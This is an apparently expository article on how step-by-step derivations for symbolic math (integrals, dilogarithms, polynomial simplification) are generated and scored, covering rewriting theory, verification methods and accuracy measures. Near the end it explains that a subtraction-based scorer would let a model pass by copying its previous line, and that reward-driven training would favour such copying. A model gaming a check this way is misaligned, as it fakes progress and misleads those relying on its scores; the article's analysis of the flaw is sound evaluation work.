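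The input is a simple expression and a list of identities. The generator applies randomly chosen identities to random parts of the expression and saves every intermediate result. It then reverses the order of the results. For each line, it tries every identity on every part and keeps the operations that produce the next line. The output is a derivation from the complicated expression to the simple one, with the operation for each step. This method resembles the backward generation of integrals, but it supplies the intermediate steps as well as the problem and the answer.

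One of Shih's tasks involves the dilogarithm, a function defined by the infinite sum x + x²/4 + x³/9 + …. Shih used three identities and up to seven scrambling steps per derivation to produce 100,000 derivations, with about 478,000 steps in total. A small transformer trained on them fully simplified 4,731 of 4,737 test expressions.

The recorded derivation is rarely the only good one. In Shih's other task, simplifying formulas for particle collisions, an average of 6.2 different operations lead from one line to the next. Shih counted all of them as correct during training, which raised the share of solved problems from 73% to 98% on the smallest version of the task. The recorded derivation may also be longer than necessary because the scrambling is random. For dilogarithms scrambled ten times, the model needed about eight steps on average. Every step in a scrambled derivation can be correct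 even though a person would never simplify the expression that way.

### What the guarantee covers

Shafiq and colleagues call exact computation the "unique selling point" of computer algebra. The strength of the guarantee it provides depends first on whether a program can tell if two expressions are equal. A program can always do this for polynomials by computing and comparing their normal forms.

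No program can determine in every case whether two formulas are equal. Two formulas are equal when their difference is zero everywhere, and in 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can decide whether this is so for every formula built from numbers, a variable, addition, multiplication, the sine, the exponential function and the absolute value.

The basic idea is that the sine can pick out whole numbers, because sin(πx) is zero only when x is a whole number. Suppose we want to know whether a polynomial equation p(x, y) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. The formula

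p(x, y)² + sin²(πx) + sin²(πy)

is a sum of squares, so it is zero only where all three terms are zero, which happens exactly at the whole-number solutions. With large enough multipliers on the terms, one can turn this into a formula f that is still zero at the solutions but is at least 1 everywhere if there are none. Then |f − 1| − (f − 1) is zero everywhere if the equation has no solution, and equals 2 at any solution. A general test for zero would therefore tell us which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. No procedure can do that for all equations, as Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970. (Further work reduces the formula to one variable.)

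The theorem is about the worst cases, and programs handle many ordinary formulas well. For example, SymPy's simplify function turns sin²(x) + cos²(x) into 1. *Simplification*, part of SymPy's tutorial, explains that simplify tries to apply dozens of more specialized functions in an intelligent way. The one for trigonometry applies various identities and then picks the "best" result by a rule of thumb, according to the documentation of Diofant, a program derived from SymPy. Wolfram Research's *Simplify* (1988), the manual page for the equivalent function in Mathematica, warns that results may even depend on the names of the variables.

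If a simplification function applies only correct rules and reduces the difference between two expressions to zero, the expressions are equal. They may still be equal when it fails to reach zero, because the program may not have found the right identities. This limitation affects checking steps more than producing them, because a generator that applies a known identity to sin²(x) + cos²(x) never has to decide whether two arbitrary formulas are equal. But the rules it applies must be correct, and several common ones hold only under certain conditions.

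A function has infinitely many integrals, which differ by a constant, and SymPy returns only one of them. Suppose a derivation starts with f(x) = x² + 3. Differentiating both sides gives f′(x) = 2x, and then integrating both sides gives f(x) = x², which contradicts the first line. Meadows and colleagues allow for the missing constant in their generator but leave out double integrals, where a constant C missing from the first integral becomes a missing term Cx in the second.

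**Restricted domains.** Most programs simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, although the first expression has no value at x = 1. Similarly, √(x²) equals x only if x is not negative. Dividing both sides of an equation is riskier. Line 6 of the derivation above is G(a) = 0, so a generator that divided both sides by G(a) without checking for zero would get 1 = 0, and every later line that used this result would be unreliable.

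The substitution of y for log x in Ünsal and colleagues' example requires x to be positive over the real numbers. This adds no new restriction, because the integral already contains log x. If the engine made the same substitution in the integral of x, the steps would cover only positive x, although the answer, x²/2, is correct for all x.

**Terms left out on purpose.** One of Shih's identities for the dilogarithm, written Li₂, replaces Li₂(z) with −Li₂(1 − z). The full identity is

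Li₂(z) = −Li₂(1 − z) + π²/6 − ln(z) ln(1 − z).

Shih drops the last two terms because the aim is to simplify only the part with dilogarithms. At z = 1/2, the shortened version makes Li₂(1/2) equal to its own negative, and therefore zero, but its actual value is about 0.58. The derivations are correct in the sense Shih intends, but someone who needs the value of the original expression has to restore the omitted terms.

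A program can apply a correct rule incorrectly. In 2014 the mathematicians Antonio Durán, Mario Pérez and Juan Luis Varona reported that Mathematica had given them wrong determinants for matrices of large whole numbers, and sometimes different answers when they repeated the same calculation. These determinants need only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so Richardson's theorem does not explain the errors. Meurer lists four conditions for automatic simplification and writes that the first, that the rule be correct, often does not hold. Most of the SymPy failures that Ünsal and colleagues found were less serious, because SymPy found no solution and a generator can discard those problems, whereas nothing flags a wrong line for removal.

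### Checking the steps independently

Sharma and colleagues validated their data by applying the recorded rules and differentiating the resulting integrals. This check is easy to repeat by hand. Their paper gives the integral of x + arcsin²(x) as

x²/2 + x arcsin²(x) + 3x + 2√(1 − x²) arcsin(x).

The derivative of this expression is x + arcsin²(x) + 5, so the term 3x should be −2x. The error may be only a misprint in the table, but it shows that differentiation exposes mistakes quickly.

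Differentiating only the final answer does not test the steps, since two errors along the way could cancel out. But one can also differentiate the intermediate lines. If a step of integration by parts claims that

∫ xeˣ dx = xeˣ − ∫ eˣ dx,

the derivative of the left side is xeˣ and that of the right side is eˣ + xeˣ − eˣ, which is the same. Neither integral has to be solved for this. The check cannot detect a missing constant, because constants disappear when we differentiate. It also leaves the program with two formulas to compare, which brings back the problem of deciding whether they are equal.

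Another way to check the steps is to substitute numbers. At x = 1 and y = 2, every line from P₀ to P₅ equals 122. If a faulty program had written 8y instead of 8y² in P₃, that line would equal 106 instead of 122.

Substituting x = 1 and y = 1 would miss the error, because y and y² are the same when y is 1, so the faulty line and the correct one both equal 50. Choosing the numbers at random from a large range makes such coincidences very unlikely. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most 6 in one variable is zero at no more than six points. Two different polynomials of degree up to 6 are therefore equal at a random one of a million values with a probability of at most 6 in a million. The same bound holds for two variables if we draw each at random from a million values and the total degree is at most 6. With a second, independent draw, the chance of missing the error falls below 4 in 100 billion.

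There is no such bound for formulas in general. Sine is zero at infinitely many points, and |x| − x is zero for every positive x, so a test that used only positive numbers would never distinguish |x| from x. Rounding is another difficulty. SymPy's *Basic Operations* gives an example in which rounding error makes cos²(1) + sin²(1) − 1 evaluate to around 10⁻¹²⁴ instead of exactly zero. A program must decide whether to treat such a value as zero.

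Numerical checks are still very good at exposing wrong lines. In *Generate, Verify, Refine*, Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026) combine them with differentiation to check integrals proposed by language models. In one example, a model gives the integral of x² log(1 + x) from 0 to 1 as (1/3) log 2 − 5/9, which is about −0.325. The true value is about 0.184. After feedback from the check, the model gives the correct answer, (2/3) log 2 − 5/18.

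Belyy and colleagues also apply the checks to single steps. When a model suggests rewriting an integral, the algebra system first confirms that the old and new versions are equal. For an integral containing x³ and powers of log(2 + x), for instance, a model suggested replacing x³ with

(x + 2)³ − 6(x + 2)² + 12(x + 2) − 8.

The two polynomials are equal, so an exact check is possible. Neither the algebra system nor the language model had solved the original integral, but the language model solved the rewritten one.

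The strictest check is to export each step to a proof assistant such as Lean. Then only the small core program that verifies the inferences has to be free of errors, not the whole algebra library. This is largely automatic for polynomials, because Lean's mathematical library has a procedure called ring that proves equalities such as P₂ = P₃. Exporting also makes conditions explicit. For example, Lean rejects the claim that (x² − 1)/(x − 1) equals x + 1 for every x, so the exported step has to include the assumption that x is not 1.

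Ünsal and colleagues compare their engine to a proof assistant because in both cases a model proposes an action and a separate program checks whether it is allowed. But their engine does not prove its rules, and neither do the other generators described here. Exporting the steps to a proof assistant would fix this, but would require correctly translating every operator and condition, since a proof of a mistranslated step is no evidence for the original.

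## Why each problem is given only one correct sequence of steps

A derivation can be free of errors and still differ from the one that the generator stored. Consider the polynomial

(2x + 3x) × 4 + (x + 2x) × 2,

whose normal form is 26x. One student might collect like terms in both brackets before multiplying anything. Another might finish the first product before starting on the second. Both write only correct lines and both reach 26x, but their lines are not the same. A program that compares each line with a single stored derivation will mark at least one of them wrong. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the order of the steps in advance, so that only one sequence counts as correct.

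### One final form, many routes

Term rewriting theory, the study of how rules replace expressions step by step, explains why both students end at 26x. Each rule works in only one direction, for example from 2x + 3x to 5x. When no more rules apply, the expression is in normal form.

A set of rules terminates if every sequence of steps eventually stops. The rules for multiplying out brackets and collecting like terms terminate. They would no longer do so if we added a rule for taking out common factors, because we could then turn x(x + 1) into x² + x and back forever.

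A set of rules is confluent if, whenever two sequences of steps lead from one expression to different results, further steps can lead from both results to a common expression. In the example, collecting terms in the first bracket gives 5x × 4 + (x + 2x) × 2, and collecting terms in the second gives (2x + 3x) × 4 + 3x × 2. One more step turns either result into 5x × 4 + 3x × 2.

Termination and confluence together give every expression exactly one normal form. Termination ensures that rewriting stops. Confluence ensures that any two expressions reached from the same starting expression can be rewritten to a common one. If rewriting has stopped at both, no rule applies to either, so they must already be the same expression.

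Choosing the next step also requires a strategy, which is a rule for picking the part of the expression to rewrite. If the strategy always leaves exactly one choice, every expression has exactly one sequence of steps, but another strategy may give a different sequence. The table compares Agarwal and colleagues' schedule, which does all the factor steps first, with a standard strategy called leftmost-innermost, which picks the leftmost part that a rule can rewrite and that contains no smaller such part.

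| Line | All factor steps first | Leftmost-innermost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2x + 3x) × 4 + (x + 2x) × 2 | (2x + 3x) × 4 + (x + 2x) × 2 |
| 1 | 5x × 4 + (x + 2x) × 2 | 5x × 4 + (x + 2x) × 2 |
| 2 | 5x × 4 + 3x × 2 | 20x + (x + 2x) × 2 |
| 3 | 20x + 3x × 2 | 20x + 3x × 2 |
| 4 | 20x + 6x | 20x + 6x |
| 5 | 26x | 26x |

The derivations differ only in line 2. That is enough to make one of them wrong if every line has to match.

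### How many orders are valid

Suppose each of k products needs one simplification and then one multiplication, and the sum comes last. The 2k steps before the sum can be arranged in (2k)! orders. In half of these, the first product's simplification comes before its multiplication. Half of those also have the second product's steps in the right order, and so on for each product, which leaves (2k)!/2ᵏ valid orders. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the same numbers under *a(n) = (2n)!/2^n*, where one contributor describes them as the number of ways to put socks and shoes on an animal with n legs if each sock has to go on before its shoe.

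| Products | Valid orders | Chance of matching the stored order by picking each next step at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 in 8 |
| 3 | 90 | 1 in 162 |
| 4 | 2,520 | 1 in 6,144 |
| 5 | 113,400 | 1 in 375,000 |

A model that picked each valid order with equal probability would match the stored one one time in six for two products and one time in ninety for three, even if it made no algebraic errors. Picking each next step at random makes a match even less likely. Orders that finish one product early leave fewer choices later, so random picks produce them more often, whereas the stored order postpones all the multiplications and so leaves several choices available for as long as possible. Agarwal and colleagues' Medium terms setting allows up to five products, so the last row is within the range of their data.

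These counts are low because they exclude sequences that multiply before collecting like terms. Turning (2x + 3x) × 4 into 8x + 12x and then into 20x is just as correct. If each product allows both methods, the two-product example has 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 valid sequences.

### How Agarwal and colleagues obtain a single sequence

The fixed order of steps depends on excluding nested expressions, such as those Lample and Charton's generator can produce. Agarwal and colleagues think it is hard to define a unique sequence of steps for these expressions, which would make whole derivations harder to evaluate.

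When a factor contains a product of its own, we can't finish all the simplifications before the first multiplication. In x × (x × (x + x) + 2x²), for example, we have to collect x + x, multiply x by 2x, and then collect 2x² + 2x² before we can carry out the outer multiplication, which gives 4x³.

A single correct sequence is hard to define for nested expressions, but it is possible. The leftmost-innermost strategy gives exactly one here, the four steps just described. A generator for nested expressions would need more conventions, for instance on whether to collect terms or multiply out first when both are possible at the same place. It would also need new labels for the steps, since "simplify a factor" could now mean a whole calculation. Agarwal and colleagues' restriction keeps the conventions few and the labels clear, but it is not needed for uniqueness.

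The size of a step is another convention. Agarwal and colleagues call their larger steps COARSE and the smaller ones, which handle one term or one pair at a time, FINER. Their own example, which starts from

2y² × (3y¹ + 4) + (5x² + x¹y¹) × 3x¹ × 2,

takes five COARSE steps. It takes seven FINER steps if we count one for each term with a superfluous exponent (3y¹, x¹y¹ and 3x¹), three multiplications and one addition.

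The same problem therefore has two reference derivations, each the only correct one for its step size. A model that had learned COARSE steps perfectly would fail this problem if its answer were marked against the FINER derivation. The schedule also rules out more valid orders when the steps are smaller. The example has 6 valid orders with COARSE steps and 60 with FINER steps. The number is higher with FINER steps because the second product has two terms to simplify, in either order, and three factors, of which we can multiply either neighboring pair first. Neither step size gave higher accuracy in every setting.

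### What the fixed schedule costs

One objection is that a high score shows only that a model can follow one fixed order of steps. Lacker (2020) read an early version of the work this way in *relevant ICLR 2021 submissions*, a discussion thread among Lean users. In Lacker's view, the researchers had tried to train a transformer to imitate an existing simplification algorithm and had not quite succeeded. Lacker still found the result useful as evidence of what transformers cannot do.

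At every step, the model has to find the part of the polynomial to work on and the kind of simplification it needs. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to automated theorem proving, where a program searches for a proof, but they also concede that their task is much simpler because only one simplification is applicable at each step. On their conference poster, they describe the task as having "some notion of search", in contrast to logic tasks, which involve a search over proof tactics.

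In one additional experiment, the model had to mark the part of the polynomial it was going to rewrite before rewriting it. The marking steps made up half of each derivation but caused less than 6% of the errors in every setting. This suggests that the models had learned to choose the next step well and mostly made mistakes in carrying it out.

Integration is different because the choice of the next step can decide whether the problem gets solved. Ünsal and colleagues' symbolic engine accepts any valid action, and their model proposes up to five at a time. If the most promising one doesn't lead to a solution, the program can try another. It explored 12.9 expressions on average for each integral it solved, compared with 25.6 for SymPy's step-by-step integrator. It also used the substitution u = sin(2x) to solve an integral that SymPy had failed to solve. A test based on stored SymPy derivations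 could not have included that problem.

A problem can have only one correct derivation and still leave a model to choose between valid steps. Saparov and He (2022) built a dataset of such problems in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. Each problem consists of simple English statements and has a unique proof. In one, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals. The task is to decide whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. After deriving that Fae is a carnivore, a model can validly conclude either that Fae is not herbivorous or that Fae is a mammal, but the second conclusion does not help complete the task.

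Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, which were good at producing valid single steps. But when several valid steps were available, the models sometimes chose one that did not help, and then often failed to complete the proof. They made this mistake much less often when the statements agreed with the real world, which suggests that they relied partly on information about cats and mammals from their training. Both models date from 2022 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It still shows that a dataset can test whether a model picks a useful step even when each problem has only one proof.

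Polynomial simplification cannot test this in the same way, whatever order of steps is prescribed, because the task involves no hard search. The rules are confluent, so no valid step leads to a dead end, and a model that always took the first simplification it found would still reach the normal form.

A model trained on a fixed order of steps never encounters a line such as 20x + (x + 2x) × 2, in which one product is finished and the other still contains like terms. A student who understood the rules could easily continue from there. The model might fail, and a test that used only lines produced by the same order would not reveal it.

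The restriction to sums of products also means that a model can get a perfect score without simplifying a bracket inside another bracket, so the score is no evidence that it can apply the same few rules at any depth of nesting.

### What the schedule makes possible

Allowing only one sequence of steps makes marking simple. A program compares each line with one stored line, and nobody has to judge whether an unexpected line is a mistake or a valid alternative. The first line that does not match is the first error. Since the schedule determines what kind of step should have produced that line, Agarwal and colleagues could count how many derivations first went wrong in a factor step, a multiplication step or a sum step. If several orders were valid, the first mismatch might only mean that the model had started with a different product.

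A single correct next line also makes the training target unambiguous. If the training data contained both orders of the factor steps equally often, a network at the start of the two-product example could do no better than give each of the two next lines a probability of one half.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that their measure of a model's confidence works because only one output is correct for each input. They compared the probabilities of the model's two best outputs and took the natural logarithm of their ratio. They usually counted the model as sure if the result was above 5, which means that the best output was more than about 150 times as probable as the runner-up. In their main results for one variable, at least 99.8% of the outputs above the threshold were correct. If two next lines were equally good, even a perfect model would give both the same probability, so the logarithm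 would be 0 and the model would look completely unsure.

### Storing several correct derivations

Researchers who work on logical proofs have tried keeping all the correct derivations instead of one. In *PRover*, Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained a network on computer-generated facts and rules in English to decide whether a statement was true and produce a proof. In a typical problem, taken from later work on the same data, Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are big and young are quiet. The network has to prove that Charlie is quiet.

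A proof in this work is a graph, a diagram with arrows from each fact or rule to the rule that uses it. The graph does not record which of two independent steps came first. If we drew the two-product polynomial this way, an arrow would lead from each simplification to its multiplication and from both multiplications to the sum, and all six orders would become the same graph. The 24 sequences would become four graphs, because graphs keep differences in method, and each product could still be either simplified first or multiplied out first.

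To allow for different methods, Saha and colleagues gave PRover credit for a proof if it exactly matched any of the stored proofs. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) used the same rule in *ProofWriter* for a network that writes its proofs as text. Their data contain every possible proof of every provable statement, more than 3,000 for some questions. They still needed a single target for training, so they picked one of the shortest proofs at random. Even though any stored proof was accepted, both networks gave correct answers more often than correct proofs. They answered about 99% of the questions correctly, but PRover's proofs were correct for 87.1% and ProofWriter's for 96.2%. For questions that needed five levels of reasoning, the proofs were correct for 65.1% and 86.4% respectively.

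A network can also be trained on all the proofs. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *multiPRover*, first treated each stored proof as a separate training example. They scored the network out of 100, combining the share of its predicted proofs that are correct with the share of stored proofs that it finds. The score fell slightly, from 84.7 to 83.7, probably because the same question now came with different targets. When they made the network produce three proofs for every question, the score dropped to 47.2, since most questions have only one and the extra proofs were wrong.

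They solved this by training the network to produce the whole set of proofs together. During training, a matching procedure pairs the predicted proofs with the stored ones so that the total error is as small as possible, which means the order of the predictions does not matter. The best version generates one proof after another, each based on the previous ones, and stops when it produces an empty one. It scored 88.7. Part of this gain comes from how the score is calculated, because a network that gives one proof per question can find at most 92% of the stored proofs on average.

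Conflicting targets may matter more for polynomials than the small drop from 84.7 to 83.7 suggests. Only about 13% of the questions in this dataset have more than one proof, rising to 23% for the deepest questions. In the polynomial task, every problem with at least two unfinished products has several valid orders for its steps.

Storing every derivation also becomes impractical as problems grow. Tafjord and colleagues could list all their proofs because each problem involves only a few people and properties. A polynomial with five products would need 113,400 stored derivations just to cover the different orders of steps. A generator could store graphs instead, or a program could mark answers by checking each step against the rules and accepting any valid order.

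Some correct derivations, however, contain hardly any reasoning. Saha and colleagues give the example of a statement that can be derived through several rules but is also among the given facts. The original PRover gave that fact as its proof, which is correct but shows little about whether the network can reason. The equivalent in algebra is to write 26x directly below the starting polynomial, which is a valid step because the two lines are equal. A marker that accepts any valid order therefore still needs a rule for how much a model may do in a single step.

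## How a whole derivation is scored

A scorer can count correct answers, correct steps or correct derivations. The results for polynomials include all three:

- Endpoint accuracy is the share of problems for which a model that predicts only the final form gets it right.
- Step accuracy is the share of individual steps that are correct.
- Full-proof accuracy is the share of derivations in which every step is correct.

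For one variable and large coefficients, Agarwal and colleagues report an endpoint accuracy of 85.87%, a step accuracy of 96.25% and a full-proof accuracy of 83.5%. The step and full-proof figures describe the same outputs of one model. The endpoint figure comes from a different model, trained to produce the final form directly, so the gap between the endpoint and full-proof figures compares two ways of training. The comparison also slightly favors the endpoint model, which has no intermediate lines to get wrong.

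Step accuracy depends on how finely the derivation is divided. In the No Backtrack setting with two variables and infix notation, full-proof accuracy was almost the same for COARSE and FINER steps (72.7% and 72.5%), but step accuracy was 93.13% for COARSE and 94.64% for FINER, since the errors in a longer derivation are spread over more steps. Adding easy steps can also raise step accuracy. When the model had to mark each part of the polynomial before rewriting it, step accuracy for large coefficients rose from 95.97% to 97.86%, but full-proof accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.3%.

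Full-proof accuracy avoids this problem by giving no partial credit. *Computational Algebra with Attention* (2025) scores a related task the same way. A transformer multiplies two to four polynomials one after another, writing down each running product, and succeeds only if the whole sequence is correct.

### From single steps to whole derivations

If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent of each other, a derivation with n steps is entirely correct with probability pⁿ. A step accuracy of 96.25% and a full-proof accuracy of 83.5% fit a length of

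n = ln 0.835 / ln 0.9625 ≈ 4.7 steps.

The same step accuracy would give much worse results for longer derivations:

| Steps | Full-proof accuracy if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 81% | 96% |
| 20 | 47% | 25% | 96% |
| 100 | 2% | 0% | 96% |

The last two columns assume that all derivations have the same length, but not that errors are independent. Full-proof accuracy is lowest when the errors are spread over as many derivations as possible. It is highest when they are concentrated in a few derivations that are wrong at every step.

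The error counts that Agarwal and colleagues publish allow a check on the estimate of 4.7 steps. Their percentages fit a test of 1,000 derivations, of which 165 contain a mistake, with 185 wrong steps overall. If those 185 are 3.75% of all steps, the average derivation has about 4.9 steps. If errors were independent, about 83% of derivations of that length would be fully correct, which is very close to the actual figure.

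Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate the length of task a model can complete. At step accuracy p, a model has an even chance of finishing about ln 0.5 / ln p steps without a mistake. That is 18 steps at an accuracy of 96.25%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so small improvements in step accuracy matter a great deal for long derivations. Sinha and colleagues note that the formula assumes constant step accuracy, independent errors and no self-correction, and their experiments show that these assumptions often fail for language models.

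One reason is that some problems are harder than others. When Agarwal and colleagues tested the model trained on small coefficients with large ones, it got 68.02% of the steps right and 31% of the derivations. With 4.9 steps per derivation, independent errors would have left only about 15% of the derivations fully correct, so the errors must have clustered. One mistake cannot have caused the next, because the model received the correct previous line at every step. A likelier explanation is that an unfamiliar number in a polynomial tends to reappear in line after line. Differences in length may also contribute, since short derivations are more likely to be fully correct when the error rate is high.

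In other settings, a mistake does make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues had language models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. This did not happen with Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer. Many smaller models also became less accurate over time even when their history was completely correct, so p was not constant for them.

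A clear example of correlated success comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test in which language models complete chains of tasks by sending requests to other programs. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the individual tasks. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of twenty, but it completed 72.7%. A model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones too, but part of the gap comes from the scoring, which skips some of the intermediate checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that errors often follow errors in such tasks, but some of this may reflect the difficulty of the task.

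### Four ways to mark a line

All these percentages depend on what counts as a correct line. Consider again the polynomial (2x + 3x) × 4 + (x + 2x) × 2. After collecting terms in the first bracket, the model has to rewrite

5x × 4 + (x + 2x) × 2,

and the next line of the reference derivation is 5x × 4 + 3x × 2. A scorer could accept only this exact text, or ignore the order of the terms by sorting them first. It could also accept anything symbolically equivalent, meaning any expression that denotes the same polynomial. Finally, it could ignore the reference and check whether one permitted rule leads from the previous line to the new one.

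| What the model writes | Identical text | Identical after sorting | Symbolic equivalence | One permitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x × 2 + 5x × 4 (terms reordered) | Wrong | Right | Right | Right if reordering terms is free |
| 20x + (x + 2x) × 2 (steps reordered) | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 5x × 4 + (x + 2x) × 2 (line copied) | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 26x (jump to the end) | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
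| 5x × 4 + 4x × 2, then 20x + 3x × 2 (error undone) | Wrong, then right | Wrong, then right | Wrong, then right | Both wrong |

The derivation in the last row fails under all four rules, but only the rule checker finds two mistakes. It rejects the line 20x + 3x × 2 because that line does not follow from the model's previous line, even though it agrees with the reference. If the model went on to write 26x, a scorer that checked only the final form would detect neither mistake.

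Requiring identical text is the easiest rule to apply, but it can greatly underestimate a model. In *Learning to Compute Products of Polynomials with Transformers*, Song, Wang and Chen (2026) scored the same outputs with a series of measures, from identical text down to merely well-formed output. They illustrate the series with the target 116x⁹y³ − 7x². The table shows the strictest measure each output satisfies. The descriptions from the fourth row on are inferred from the examples.

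| Output | Measure | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| 116x⁹y³ − 7x² | SA | The exact text |
| −7x² + 116x⁹y³ | CA | The text after sorting |
| 26x⁹y³ − 7x² + 90x⁹y³ | MA | The polynomial it denotes |
| 113x⁹y³ − 7x² | C2A | The first two digits and the number of digits of each coefficient |
| 143x⁹y³ − 7x² | C1A | The first digit and the number of digits of each coefficient |
| 14x⁹y³ − 7x² | SSA | The powers and the signs |
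| 14x⁹y³ + 7x² | SPA | The powers |
| 14x⁸y³ + 7x | NA | The number of terms |

For one way of writing short polynomials in three variables, 65.54% of a transformer's outputs matched the exact text of the product. The share was 97.85% when the terms were sorted before comparison and 98.27% when any symbolically equivalent answer counted, so almost a third of the outputs were correct products with the terms in a different order.

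The looser measures help locate errors. For polynomials of degree 7 in one variable, with numbers split into digits, the same kind of model got no product completely right. But the powers were right in 94.36% of the products, and both powers and signs in 85.88%. The share fell to 9.48% when the first digit and the number of digits of each coefficient also had to match. The model had learned which terms a product should contain but not how to compute their coefficients.

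Sorting is not enough when an answer has several equally simple forms. *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning* (2022) describes a transformer that simplifies formulas with dilogarithms, the functions in one of Shih's tasks. It matched the stored answer 53% of the time, but reached 91% accuracy when any equivalent simple form counted. Another solution is to choose one form in advance and train the model on it, which gave 92% accuracy.

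### Checking a line against the rules

A rule checker needs a precise definition of a single step. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses the standard definition from term rewriting. A rule is an equation such as ax + bx = (a + b)x. Applying it means finding a part of the expression that matches the left side for some choice of the letters, replacing that part with the corresponding right side, and leaving everything else unchanged. For example, x + 2x matches with a = 1 and b = 2, so 3x can replace it if the rule includes adding 1 and 2.

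The checker can apply every rule at every position in the old line and test whether any result matches the new line. This lets it accept all six valid orders of the two-product example without storing any of them.

A definition of a step that allowed any number of rules at once would be far too generous. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* gives an extreme example, in which a one-step "proof" of a very complicated identity cites all the axioms and can still be formally correct. A sensible compromise is to allow several rules in one line if they change separate parts of the expression. A model could then collect the terms in both brackets of a product in one line, but would need another line to multiply the brackets out.

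A scorer could also try to fill in the missing steps after a jump. Peng, Ji and Xiong (2025), in *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models*, built a system in which a language model suggests only the main stages of a polynomial factorization. A program then looks for a chain of single-rule steps between one stage and the next, using an e-graph, a data structure that compactly stores many equal expressions. The system was meant to solve problems, but a scorer could use the same search to tell a short jump from a long one. The scorer would still have to set a limit, because a search with enough time could connect the starting polynomial to 26x.

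Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace valid if its steps are correct under the rules of the task and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. For a simplification, as well as checking each step, a checker should therefore confirm that the derivation starts from the given polynomial and ends in its normal form. Otherwise, a model could pass by making one correct step and stopping.

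### How a copied line could pass

Agarwal and colleagues write that they measured accuracy, for both endpoint and step-by-step models, by subtracting the reference expression from the model's output and checking whether SymPy simplified the difference to zero. On its own, this test cannot distinguish one line of a simplification from another, because all the lines are equal as polynomials. If the model should turn P₂ into P₃ but outputs P₂ again, the difference is still zero and the output is counted as correct.

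A program that always copied its input would therefore get a full-proof accuracy of 100%. Its endpoint accuracy would also be 100%, because the starting polynomial equals its own normal form. This gap is an inference from the published description. Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss it, and there is no sign that their models benefited from it.

The appendix to the paper by Agarwal and colleagues gives a rule that sounds stricter, requiring all the intermediate steps and the final polynomial to match the ground truth. This could mean that they also compared the text, or it could loosely describe the same subtraction. The code might settle the question, but Microsoft's web page for the paper does not link to any.

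The main results probably hold in either case. The models were trained to reproduce reference lines, which always differ from the line before, so they were unlikely to copy the previous line. Subtraction would also catch a wrong product, because it changes the value of the polynomial. It would miss omissions, such as a factor step that leaves 2x + 3x unchanged. If the scoring relied on subtraction alone, the published share of factor-step errors could be too low.

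The same problem arises in the experiment where the model had to mark the part it was about to rewrite. Marks do not change the value of a polynomial, so a scorer that removed them before subtracting would accept a mark in the wrong place. The low error rate for marking would then be weak evidence that the model had chosen the right part.

Comparing expression trees instead of values would not completely solve the problem. In the example, P₀ and P₁ differ only in that 3y¹ becomes 3y, and SymPy makes this change as soon as it loads the expression, so the two lines would have identical trees. Because each problem has a single reference derivation, the simplest remedy is to sort the terms and compare the text before SymPy processes it.

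The gap would matter much more for a model trained by trial and error with this test as its reward. Training would favor copying, because a copied line always passes while a real attempt at multiplication sometimes fails.

The opposite error, rejecting a correct line, is unlikely for polynomials but possible for other formulas, because SymPy's simplify function has no guarantees, according to documentation hosted by JuliaHub.

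### Continuing after a mistake

When a model makes a mistake, the scorer can let it continue from its own line or give it the correct one. Giving the model the correct previous line at every step is called teacher forcing, and Agarwal and colleagues used it for their published results. They also tried feeding each output back in as the next input, and found that models never recovered from a mistake. They concluded that full-proof accuracy with teacher forcing is a lower bound on the accuracy without it.

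In fact, the two are exactly equal if the scorer requires identical text and the model uses greedy decoding. In greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable next symbol, so the same input always produces the same output. Let r₀, r₁, …, rₙ be the lines of the reference derivation, and let f(L) be the line that the model writes after line L. With teacher forcing, the derivation is correct if

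f(rᵢ₋₁) = rᵢ for every step i.

When the model is not given the reference steps along the way, it starts from the first reference expression, m₀ = r₀, and produces each later step from its own previous one, mᵢ = f(mᵢ₋₁). The derivation is correct if mᵢ equals the reference step rᵢ for every i.

Suppose the derivation is correct with teacher forcing. The model's first line m₀ is r₀ by definition. If mᵢ₋₁ = rᵢ₋₁, then

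mᵢ = f(mᵢ₋₁) = f(rᵢ₋₁) = rᵢ,

so the next line matches as well. By induction, all of them do. Conversely, if all the model's own lines match the reference, then f(rᵢ₋₁) = f(mᵢ₋₁) = mᵢ = rᵢ, so every step is also correct with teacher forcing.

This is because the model receives the same inputs in both cases until its first mistake, after which the derivation has failed either way. This also holds for a model that sees all the earlier lines. If the model chooses symbols at random according to their probabilities, a particular derivation may turn out differently in the two cases, but the chance of getting every line right is the same.

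Step accuracy can differ considerably. Suppose the model collects x + 2x as 4x and continues from its own line:

5x × 4 + 4x × 2 → 20x + 4x × 2 → 20x + 8x → 28x.

Comparing the lines with the reference gives four errors, although the model made only one mistake. Teacher forcing would count one error if the model continued properly from the correct lines. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy by scoring each update as right or wrong, regardless of whether the state before it was correct. A rule checker does the same for algebra, and here it would accept every line after the first.

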